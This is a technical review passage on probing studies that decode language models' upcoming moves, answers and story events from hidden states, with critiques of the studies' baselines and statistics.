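Arghal and colleagues compare their plan decoder with uniform guessing, the easiest baseline to beat. With four possible moves, a uniform guess has a 25% chance of getting one move right and a 0.25^N chance of getting N moves in a row right, which is about 0.4% for four moves.

But actions are rarely equally common. If half of all moves in the data are "right", always predicting "right" gives a single-step accuracy of 50%. Ma and Rui's word-frequency baseline works the same way. A baseline should also match the probe's measure, so a probe judged by top-5 accuracy has to beat a list of the five most common tokens.

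Prefix accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common sequence of actions. Suppose half of all runs begin with "right", and an agent that has just moved right does so again 80% of the time. Then about 26% of runs (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) begin with four moves to the right. A decoder with a prefix accuracy of 10% would beat uniform guessing by a factor of about 25, but it would do worse than guessing "right, right, right, right" for every grid.

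Even a baseline that always predicts the most common sequence uses nothing specific to the problem, whereas a text-only baseline can use the prompt. For whole paragraphs, Pochinkov and colleagues instead give a model the first few tokens of the real next paragraph, with no other context, and let it write the rest. The text they decoded from the hidden states resembled the real paragraph about as closely as the text the model wrote from five tokens.

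## How many moves ahead can be decoded when a model stacks blocks or crosses a grid?

In a block puzzle, linear probes correctly predicted the sixth step of a model's plan from hidden states at the first step 51% of the time. In a grid, a larger decoder predicted an agent's first five moves without a mistake in 7.3% of runs. Both figures are well above random guessing, but plans and routes in these tasks follow patterns that an observer could use to beat random guessing easily without access to any hidden state.

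### Six steps, three moves

Men and colleagues ran the block study, to their knowledge the first to examine how planning works inside a large language model. They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and its relative Vicuna-7B, on 567 puzzles with optimal solutions. The puzzles had four to six coloured blocks, and the solutions had two, four or six steps. Picking up a block and stacking it count as separate steps, so a six-step plan contains three moves.

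For each decision, the models filled in one word instead of writing a whole plan. The prompt gave the rules, the starting piles, the goal piles and the beginning of a step, such as "pick-up", and the model supplied the next word. In a stacking step, the prompt already named the block in hand, so the model only had to choose where to put it, either on another block or on the table.

Men and colleagues trained their probes on the solved six-step puzzles described earlier. Some of the probes predicted what was directly above and below each of the six blocks in the current layout. The possible answers were the six colours, the table and "sky" (nothing on top). Accuracy rose through the layers but was lower at step 6 than at step 2. The model's record of the blocks seems to get worse as the plan goes on, or at least harder to read.

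Other probes predicted the missing words of all six steps but were scored only on the steps still to come. At the first step, accuracy declined with distance and was 0.51 for the sixth step in Llama-2-7b-chat. The sixth step became easier to predict as the model got closer to it. Men and colleagues conclude that the middle and upper layers hold a few short-term decisions in advance when planning succeeds, and that the models have difficulty planning far ahead.

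On these figures, the horizon is five steps, or two moves, since the sixth step completes the third move. It could not have been longer, because no plan had more than six steps. (Later moves are also readable in networks trained only to play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, up to three half-moves ahead in the chess study that Nainani and colleagues cite.)

### What the prompt gives away

An accuracy of 0.51 means little without a baseline, and Men and colleagues report none. The comparisons below are this report's own, based on the published description of the puzzles and simple arithmetic.

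Guessing uniformly among six colours would be right about 17% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer might do better, especially because the sixth step is a stacking step and "table" is one of its possible answers.

With about 80 test puzzles, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.51 runs from 40% to 62%. The 0.51 is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the maximum over layers. Even so, the true figure is very unlikely to be as low as 17%, so the probes did detect some information.

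The information decoded from the hidden states may have been the goal. In one published puzzle with a four-step solution, white starts on grey, grey on red and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. In the goal, grey is on black, red is still on blue, and white and green stand alone. Anyone who compares the two layouts can see that only white and grey need to move, white to the table and grey onto black. The last step must therefore end in "table" or "black". A guess between the two is right half the time and doesn't require working out which block has to move first.

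The same comparison works for six-step plans. If three blocks move once each, there are at most three possible endings, so a guess is right at least a third of the time. The goal often narrows the choice further, because the block that moves last must end up on top of its pile. In the earlier three-block puzzle, red is at the top of the tower, so the last step must be to put red on blue. A predictor given both layouts but not the order of the moves could come close to 0.51, and on some sets of puzzles it would do better.

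Attention brings the hidden states the information such a predictor needs. To estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the next word, Men and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then averaged over the tokens in each part. The goal's influence stood out at all six steps. Recent steps had more influence than older ones. At step 5, for example, the model drew more on steps 3 and 4 than on steps 1 and 2.

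The text can also explain why the sixth step becomes easier to predict as it gets closer. By step 5, the text contains two complete moves. In a puzzle where each block moves once, that leaves only one block out of place, and anyone who has followed the moves can see where it belongs. So accuracy would rise even if the model planned nothing.

The experiment may also have underestimated the models. A hidden state in Llama-2-7b-chat contains 4,096 numbers, and 320 training puzzles are very few for fitting that many weights per colour, so more data might have raised the accuracy. The decline with distance is also slight evidence against the idea that the probes merely read the goal, since the goal reveals the last step more directly than the middle ones. A text-only baseline on the same 80 puzzles would show how much of the 0.51 comes from the prompt.

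### Hiding earlier moves from the model

Men and colleagues also tested whether earlier steps help with later ones. In attention, a transformer compares a query (a vector from the current position) with keys (one vector from each earlier position) and takes more information from positions whose keys match the query well. The researchers set the keys of all colour words in the earlier steps to zero in every layer, which largely hides those words from the model. They then restored the keys one step at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct next word rose.

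Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct word at step 6 by 0.24. For step 5, restoring step 3 helped most, raising the probability by 0.46. Men and colleagues argue that a greedy model would gain nothing from earlier decisions, so they take the result as causal proof that the models look ahead.

But a greedy model needs the earlier moves too, because the prompt describes only the starting layout, and the steps already taken are the only record of what has changed. The greedy planner from the three-block puzzle always picks up the lowest block of the goal tower that is not yet in place. After putting blue on yellow, it picks up red. If an experimenter hides the words "blue" and "yellow" in the first two steps, nothing in the input shows that blue has moved, so the planner picks up blue again. Restoring the words changes its choice back to red, even though it never plans beyond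 its next action.

The rise of 0.46 has the same explanation. At step 3 the model outputs the second block to move, and choosing the third block at step 5 requires information that the second is already in place.

Models trained on plans appear to keep this kind of record. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on valid action sequences, linear probes can tell valid actions from invalid ones and read some facts about the current layout from a model's hidden states. The probes could distinguish valid actions even where the model's output probabilities did not. Adding random walks to the training data, which cover more layouts, improved the result. All of this information concerns the present, and a greedy planner needs it as much as a look-ahead planner does.

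Earlier text can also strongly affect the choice of just the next action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped hidden states between paired runs of an agent that works with files, to see what changed the probability of a command to move a given file. In the middle layers, much of the effect came from hidden states in the history before the latest observation. Swapping only the directions from which the state of the task could be read had little effect. So an effect of the history on an action is not evidence of look-ahead, and the model does not necessarily act on the task state that can be read from its hidden states.

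A cleaner version of the block test would remove the earlier moves but keep the layout they produced. After one complete move, the rest of a six-step puzzle is an ordinary four-step puzzle with a new starting layout, and both models had trained on puzzles of that length. If a model did better with the original prompt and move history than with the equivalent four-step puzzle, the history would have to contain something useful besides the positions of the blocks.

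### Ten moves through a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in a newer model. GPT-OSS-20B guided an agent across square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, some with no inner walls and some that were full mazes. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. At each step, the model reasoned briefly, chose one of four moves, and received the updated grid. In the smallest grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest grids and 67% in the most maze-like ones.

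The published prompt contains the instructions and the current grid but no record of earlier moves. If that is all the model receives, it works out every move afresh. In the block puzzle, a model at step 6 can use attention to retrieve what it computed at step 1. The grid agent can't do this, so a plan in its hidden states at the first move can influence the fifth move only through the position the agent has reached by then. A decoder that predicts the fifth move is therefore forecasting a separate computation. The forecast would still be useful to someone monitoring the agent, but it can't be evidence of pre-caching for that move.

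For each run, Arghal and colleagues recorded the hidden states at three tokens just before the model began to reason and at three just after it finished. They labelled both sets with up to ten of the moves the agent then made. They trained the decoder on 3,000 runs, used 600 to make design choices and tested it on 300.

The decoder is a small transformer. It compresses each hidden state from 2,880 numbers to 1,024 and has ten slots, one for each future move. Every slot uses attention to read the three compressed hidden states and assigns a probability to each of the four moves.

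Arghal and colleagues' decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so later predictions cannot depend on earlier ones. They avoided an autoregressive decoder, which feeds each prediction into the next, as a language model does. Such a decoder could predict "right" for the first move and then keep predicting "right" simply because routes often go straight. A long correct sequence would then be due largely to what the decoder had learned about routes.

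This rules out one shortcut but not a similar one. All ten slots read the same hidden states. If those states encode only that the next move is "right", or that the goal lies somewhere to the right, every slot can learn to predict "right" from that alone.

The best decoder overall had two layers. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from hidden states before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the model usually gives one move a probability close to 1, so even the higher figure leaves out a lot of what the model could write down. (It can look the move up in its reasoning when it answers, so the three hidden states need not contain it.)

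The hidden states after reasoning gave better results for sequences of up to four moves, but those before reasoning did better from five moves onwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states from the broader structure of the route towards the choice of the next move. The rise from 41.5% to 66.5% for a single move is far too large to be due to chance in 300 test runs. The crossover is much less certain. If all 300 runs count, 7.3% is about 22 runs, with a margin of about three percentage points either way, so a few runs could shift where the crossover falls.

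### How unusual are five correct moves?

The only baseline in the study is uniform guessing:

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Two-layer decoder, before reasoning | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

At five moves, the decoder is about 75 times as accurate as uniform guessing. It gets the first move right in 41.5% of runs and all five in 7.3%. These figures imply that it completes the sequence in 17.6% of the runs where it gets the first move right, a calculation Arghal and colleagues don't make. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 65% for each of the four later moves, given that the earlier ones were right (0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18).

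Straight runs could explain the 7.3% rate. A decoder that reads only the first move and repeats it for every later one would match that rate if about 18% of the runs it starts correctly go straight for five moves. The rates beyond five moves are also consistent with this explanation. Of the sequences that are correct up to the fifth move, 68% are also correct at the sixth, and of those, 76% are correct at the seventh. A decoder predicting a complicated route would normally do worse with distance. The rising rates suggest that the remaining runs are easy ones, such as those along a corridor or across an open floor.

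None of this shows that straight runs are the explanation. In the 7-by-7 grids, the outer walls leave room for only four moves in a line, so any baseline would need to include common turns as well. The appendix has more decoder results but no baseline of common move sequences.

Short routes also make the 7.3% harder to interpret. The labelled sequences averaged 4.93 moves, so some runs ended before a fifth move. If the score includes the empty slots after a run ends, part of the 7.3% could come from correctly predicting that the agent will already have arrived. If the score leaves those runs out, the longer prefixes are scored on a different and smaller group of runs than the 41.5%.

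The 7.3% figure could also understate what the hidden states contain. On an open floor, a goal three cells to the right and two cells down has ten equally short routes. A decoder might correctly identify where the agent is heading and still predict "right, right, right, down, down" when the agent goes down first. Prefix accuracy counts that as a complete failure. Arghal and colleagues also sampled the agent's moves with some randomness, and its choices varied more in larger grids and in grids with more walls. When the agent takes different routes from the same starting point, no decoder can predict them all.

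The appendix also compares the predicted number of moves with the true number. The decoder was exactly right for 15.7% of runs before reasoning and 18.9% after, and its median error was one move. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as complementary evidence of a coarse plan beyond the next action. A constant guess is again the natural baseline. If route lengths were spread evenly from one to nine moves, always guessing five would be exactly right 11% of the time, with a median error of two, so the decoder would be somewhat better. If most routes had four to six moves, always guessing five would do at least as well as the decoder.

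Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the decoder to check whether it was solving the grids itself, reasoning that larger decoders would then consistently do better. The four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones, and the one-layer decoder already predicted the first move in 45.5% of runs before reasoning and 50.6% after. This is stronger evidence that the first move can be read from the hidden states than that later moves can. Even the one-layer decoder has around seven million weights or more, which is a lot to train on 3,000 runs, so the four-layer version may have overfitted. The one-layer decoder also quickly became less accurate on longer sequences. Arghal and colleagues conclude that extracting multi-step plans takes more capacity, but a decoder would also need more capacity if it were working out part of the route itself.

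### A blurred map

Part of the decoder's success could come from information about places instead of moves. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct what they call a cognitive map. The probe receives hidden states and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding beyond the edge of the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a complete map. (This is the task on which the two-layer probe described earlier far outperformed the linear one.)

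The two-layer probe labelled the goal cell correctly in 83% to 99% of cases and the agent's cell in 72% to 100%, depending on grid size. It also gave several neighbouring cells the same labels, so the map it produced was blurred. On average, the cell it rated most likely to hold the goal or the agent was less than two cells from the true one, even in 15-by-15 grids. The probe picked out walls much less clearly. After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, which fits the idea that broad spatial information gives way to information about the next move.

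A decoder can predict part of a route from hidden states that encode only a rough map of the grid. If the map places the goal below and to the right of the agent, the decoder can guess moves right and down, even if the hidden states contain no sequence of moves. This is a general problem for probes, and it arises easily on a grid because the shortest route often follows from the positions of the agent and the goal.

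To examine the agent's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues also worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

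That inference also needs a baseline, because when the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four moves shorten the route and a random move is optimal half the time. At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, though sometimes only slightly. In 11-by-11 grids, 84.1% of moves were optimal in the real grid and 77.3% were optimal on the map. If the map accurately recorded the information behind the agent's moves, more of them should be optimal on the map than in the real grid.

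Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of one cell each for the agent and the goal, which discards the uncertainty in the map. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the share of optimal moves rose above that in the real grid. But a move is more likely to be optimal for at least one of several candidates than for a single one, so some of that rise would occur for any agent.

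### Swapping one grid for another

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information with activation patching. They built pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only pairs where the model chose an optimal move in both grids. Then they copied hidden states from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other and checked whether its next move changed.

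Transferring hidden states between grids at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. These transfers covered an early, a middle and a late layer, and four locations: the whole text of the grid, only the cells that differed, and the two places where the probes had read the hidden states. Transferring at all layers together did change the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control where both grids had the same best move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the transfer did not simply disrupt the model.

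Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. The failures at single layers fit this conclusion, because a model can still read the original grid from the hidden states that weren't replaced. The successes don't isolate a plan. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens comes close to showing the model the other grid, and replacing every layer at the token before the action also replaces the vector from which the network computes the action. All of these tests concerned the next move, so the evidence about later moves shows only that they can be decoded.

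The written reasoning also hints at how far this model looks ahead. Arghal and colleagues ran a trial with hidden cells but left it out of the main study. In that trial, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step from the current cell. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier OpenAI model, focused just as narrowly but did not run into walls. The hidden states may contain more than the written reasoning, but Arghal and colleagues didn't probe them in this setting.

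### Agents with tools and written plans

Block puzzles and small grids are very different from the tasks of agents that search the web or operate software. Later research on such agents gives some evidence about upcoming actions, but it doesn't give a comparable figure for how many moves ahead can be decoded. *SPORK* (2026) describes a way to speed up agents by starting a tool call before the model finishes reasoning. In the test, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote one token and was then forced to name a tool immediately. On five benchmarks, that tool matched the one the model called after full reasoning in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases.

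The exact arguments of the call, such as the search terms, were much harder to predict, and matched in 7.6% to 83.9% of cases. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, they matched in 7.6% of cases at the start, 61.0% after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. An agent that calls the same search tool nearly every time would also score highly on tool names, so a fair baseline is to always guess the most common tool. The test also covers only the next action, and it makes the model act early instead of reading a hidden state.

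Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, followed agents over more actions. Llama-3.1-70B carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment where an agent finds, heats, cleans and puts away objects. Near the start of each task, the researchers asked the model to list the actions it would take. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and compared the two runs' hidden states just before each action. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states, which is 0 if both point in the same direction.

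The difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Just before the first action, only one history ends with a plan. By the second, both end with the same action and observation, which would bring the hidden states closer together in any case. Thoughts the agent wrote after planning can also carry parts of the plan into the replay. The drop therefore doesn't measure how fast the model forgets its plan. In Qwen3-32B, on longer tasks, the difference grew over time, to about 0.13.

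Mehta and Datta used the kind of baseline that the grid study lacks. They trained a probe to predict the size of the difference from the hidden state, and compared it with a predictor that used only the number of actions since the plan. On tasks held out from training, the probe explained 85% of the variation and the simple predictor 58%. If they had compared the probe with random guessing instead, its advantage would have included everything that the number of actions alone explains. They chose the layer using the full set of tasks, so the 85% may be slightly too high. The probe also predicts only how much the plan affects the hidden state, not which action comes later.

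In a separate test, Mehta and Datta removed old messages from the agent's history, as developers often do to save space. The agent completed 56.7% of its runs with the full history, 22.0% with only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the written plan. They report no error margins, and the conditions differed in more than the plan. Still, keeping the plan did not make up for the missing record of actions and observations. A greedy planner needs the same kind of record in the block puzzle.

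## How far ahead do hidden states reach in ordinary text, stories and step-by-step reasoning?

Unlike block puzzles and grids, ordinary text has no fixed list of moves to predict, so researchers have to choose which feature of the coming text a probe should predict. Their targets include the next few tokens, the final answer to a question, the length of the response, the topic of the next paragraph and the kind of event that comes next in a story. The distances they report range from a few tokens to several hundred, and the choice of target explains much of the difference.

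### The Tele-Lens adapter

Xu and colleagues looked for advance information in chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a logit lens with a small trained network in front of the output matrix. For a hidden state h and a token k places ahead, it computes:

adjusted hidden state = GeLU((h + eₖ)A)B

probabilities = softmax(adjusted hidden state × output matrix)

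The vector eₖ encodes the distance k, so one adapter can serve all distances. A compresses the sum to 256 numbers, and B expands the result back to the original size. Between them, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) lets the adapter compute more than a weighted sum. Training adjusts eₖ, A and B but not the output matrix.

Xu and colleagues trained separate adapters for each layer and for three targets: the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. For the answer, they dropped eₖ and considered only 20 possible answer tokens. For the length, they replaced the output matrix with a regression layer that outputs a number.

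The experiments used 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. Three require explicit calculation over many steps. In Parity, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it gets a list of links that form either one loop or two, and must determine whether two points lie on the same loop. In Subsum, it gets a list of numbers and must find the last digit of the largest sum that any subsequence can have. Another five tasks contain mathematics or logic problems in ordinary language, and the last four mainly test knowledge or reading comprehension.

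The two models were Qwen3-32B and a model with 7 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The smaller model's reasoning was more regular and shorter, at about 1,000 characters per problem compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues therefore treat its foresight as an upper bound for these tasks. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a larger model with the same training might look further ahead.

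### Counting to the last digit

On Parity, the probe could not predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit:

| Digits still to count | Probability of the correct answer, 7B model | Probability of the correct answer, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A random guess has a 0.5 probability of being right. With one digit left, the model has already written down what it needs from the earlier digits and can read the last one in the prompt, so looking one digit ahead would give it the answer. The probe found no sign that either model did this. In Cycle, too, the probe could read the answer only once the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

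Parity is an unusually strict test because a partial calculation may be useless. If the last digit has a 50% chance of changing the result, the count so far doesn't help predict the answer. A model could also have its whole procedure ready while the probe for the answer stayed at 50%, just as someone about to count the sevens in a long number knows which digits they will check, and in what order, but not whether the total will be even. The result rules out early knowledge of the answer, at least in a form this probe can read, but doesn't show how much of the procedure the model has planned.

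### A coarse guess

By contrast, on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe predicted the final answer better than chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a coarse "gist" of the answer that comes from pattern matching, rather than a precise plan the model has worked through.

Their main evidence compares three accuracies: the probe's best accuracy at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's accuracy when it answers directly without reasoning, and its accuracy after full reasoning. On almost all tasks, the early probe did worse than the direct answers, and full reasoning generally did better still. They argue that if the model had already solved the problem internally, a probe on the early hidden states should be about as accurate as full reasoning.

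The comparison is less decisive than the Parity result because some of the gap may come from the probe. The probe reads one hidden state through a narrow adapter, while a model that answers directly can use all its layers and the whole prompt. But at the first token of a long chain of thought, the model also does not have to use the answer yet, so it may well not have computed one.

The early guess is useful on some questions. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B begin its reasoning and checked the probe over the first five tokens. If the probe was very confident, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. With their stricter threshold, this happened on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but the method cut the reasoning short on just 2.8% of all problems.

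### Predictable tokens, unpredictable answers

To test how far ahead hidden states predict the reasoning text itself, Xu and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy. In the 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined, especially on knowledge tasks such as MMLU. It stayed higher for longer on Parity and Cycle.

On the parity task, the model's upcoming tokens can therefore be predicted relatively far ahead, but its answer can hardly be predicted in advance. This is because the 7B model goes through the digits in a repeated pattern, so an observer who has seen a few rounds can predict much of the next one without knowing the total. Qwen3-32B was harder to predict on every task, and the difference was largest on the tasks with a regular structure.

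Regularity also affected the predictions of reasoning length. These were unreliable on most tasks, even for the 7B model, but closely tracked the true length on Parity and Subsum. In both tasks, the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is available from the start. The predictions were poor on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the two points and cannot be read off the input in the same way. Xu and colleagues conclude that the accurate predictions on Parity and Subsum reflect a shortcut rather than a global plan.

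### Measuring shared information without a probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* takes a different approach because its researchers distrust comparisons between probes. A probe's loss depends on how hard its target is to predict, as well as on what the hidden state contains. Suppose the fifth token ahead is nearly always a comma, while the second could be any of a hundred names. A probe will have a lower loss on the fifth token even if the hidden state contains much more information about the second. The probe's size and training also affect its loss. In the paper's controlled tests, these factors strongly affected the probe scores, which did not reliably follow the true amount of information shared between the hidden state and the target.

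They therefore estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = sum, over all pairs a and b, of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Suppose A and B each take the values 1 and 2 equally often. If they always match, each matching pair has a probability of 0.5, and the mutual information is log 2, or one bit. If they are unrelated, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information is zero.

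Hidden states have too many possible values to count directly how often each pair occurs together, so the researchers trained networks to compress a block of hidden states into one of a limited set of numbered codes and reconstruct the block from its code. One code summarised the prompt's hidden states in every layer except the last, and another summarised the last-layer hidden state from which the model computes a given later token. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, then divided each result by the highest value in the same experiment. The results can therefore show how information changes with distance, but not its absolute amount.

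The models had the same design as GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of an OpenAI model from 2020. In a model trained on an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens into the output. In the path-finding task, the model received a list of links between numbered points and had to write a route of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed high along the six-point routes. On the four-point routes, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

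The difference between the tasks may partly come from the text. A path-finding prompt contains the entire graph, so it fixes the possible routes before the model writes anything. In the grammar, each new token allows continuations that the prompt did not determine. So the prompt's text alone would share more information with later tokens in path-finding than in the grammar, whether or not the model planned. The code for the prompt also covers the early layers, whose hidden states are still close to the input. Repeating the calculation with the prompt's text in place of its hidden states would show how much the model's computation adds. The researchers say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

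### Routes the model did not take

The two correct routes and the decoy in each path-finding problem had no intermediate points in common. For problems that the model solved, the researchers divided the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with the unused correct route by the information they shared with the decoy. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which the model also learns to predict several tokens at once:

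| Training | Ratio, short routes | Problems solved, short routes | Ratio, long routes | Problems solved, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above one, so the hidden states before the answer contained information about more than the route the model then wrote. This counts against the idea that the model has discarded the alternatives by the end of the prompt. A ratio also becomes large when the information about the decoy is close to zero, so the high ratios for short routes don't mean that the model gives the alternative seven times as much attention as the decoy.

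Multi-token training had only a small effect on the model's horizon. It made the decline in the grammar task slightly slower over the first ten tokens and spread the information a little more evenly over long routes. Models trained this way solved many more of the long problems and slightly fewer of the short ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* concludes that the two kinds of training showed no consistent differences.

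### Properties of a whole response

Other researchers have found information about text much further ahead by predicting less specific properties of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained two-layer probes to predict six properties of a response from hidden states at the end of the prompt:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
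- the animal that the model introduces into a story
- the option it chooses in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether it agrees with a true statement or declines to support a false one

The researchers tested eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of which had been trained to follow instructions. The probes' predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and their predictions of the other four properties beat random guessing. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, such as a second collection of mathematics problems, though less accurately. The models did much worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own responses.

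Dong and colleagues guarded against what they call first-token shortcuts. If a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in either French or English, a probe can predict "oui" over "yes" just by detecting the language of the first token. They therefore told the models to explain before choosing an option and discarded stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

These precautions don't deal with shortcuts in the prompt. One of Dong and colleagues' prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, which clearly calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. Another asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options. A probe that predicts the choice here may be detecting the kind of early guess that Xu and colleagues describe. Dong and colleagues compare their classification probes with random guessing, so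 their results don't show how much the hidden states add to what a reader could predict from the prompt.

The distances are also shorter than the phrase "whole response" suggests. The story task asks for a single sentence, and in one example the animal, a parrot, is the tenth word. The data also included hidden states from responses cut off a few tokens before the animal or the answer. If the published scores combine these with hidden states from the end of the prompt, they may overstate what a probe can read before the model starts writing.

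Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at regular intervals through the response. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They interpret this as three phases, in which the model outlines the response, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the larger plan. But the probes were trained on hidden states from the start of responses and from points shortly before the key word. They could do worse in the middle just because the hidden states there differ from the training data.

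### The next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover the content of an entire paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. One decoder transplants those hidden states into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the copy continue. The other is a linear map from the hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate program converts into text. They measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph:

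| Source of the text | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text, with the paragraph written again | 0.82 |

The linear map recovered subjects much better than details. A language model grading the results judged 76% of the map's texts to be at least in a related general field, compared with 4% from the blank prompt. Only 3% shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the transplant and 79% for paragraphs regenerated from all the preceding text. The break therefore contains a fair amount of information about the coming paragraph, but a model that can read the earlier text predicts that paragraph much better than either decoder.

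The results were weaker for complete documents. The researchers trained a linear map to predict an outline of the whole response from hidden states just after the prompt. The predicted outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%.

Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the next topic becomes readable, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics. They transplanted hidden states from single tokens around the paragraph break and compared the resulting continuations with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They see this as moderate evidence that the model focuses on the paragraph it is writing. But a model given a hidden state from the middle of the first paragraph will naturally continue that paragraph, so the method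 could miss a stored topic that the model doesn't need until later.

### The next event in a story

Most of these studies lack a good test of what hidden states reveal beyond the text itself. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) included such a test in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events and labelled each with one or more kinds of change: within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 91.9% of the marked events.

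At the end of each event, linear probes predicted which of the three labels would apply to the next event, the one after that, and so on. Jung and colleagues kept all the events from a story in the same data set and chose the layer using separate stories. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the events a probe rates most likely to have a label do have it. A constant guess gets a score equal to the share of events with that label.

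The text-only baselines used the same story up to the same character. A separate model converted this text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, either all at once or in chunks whose vectors the researchers averaged. They then trained the same kind of linear probe on the result. For the next event, the probes on hidden states did best in all four models:

| Model | Hidden states | Better text-only baseline | Constant guess |
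|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 |

How far ahead the probes can predict events depends on the baseline. They were significantly better than a constant guess for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma, but significantly better than the text-only baselines only for the next event. For the sixth event in Gemma's stories, the text-only score was 0.043 higher than the probe's.

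This pattern makes sense for stories. After two characters quarrel, a reader can expect their relationship to change again at some point, so the text alone reveals something about events well ahead. The hidden states' advantage is in predicting what comes next. Even that advantage might shrink against a stronger baseline, since Jung and colleagues tested only linear readouts from one text-embedding model.

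They also steered OLMo along the direction its probe used to predict changes between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. The same procedure did not give this control over Gemma, although the probe predicted those events about equally well in that model. Because the steering continued throughout each story, the result shows that the direction can influence a story's content, but not that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next.

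### Early plans that change

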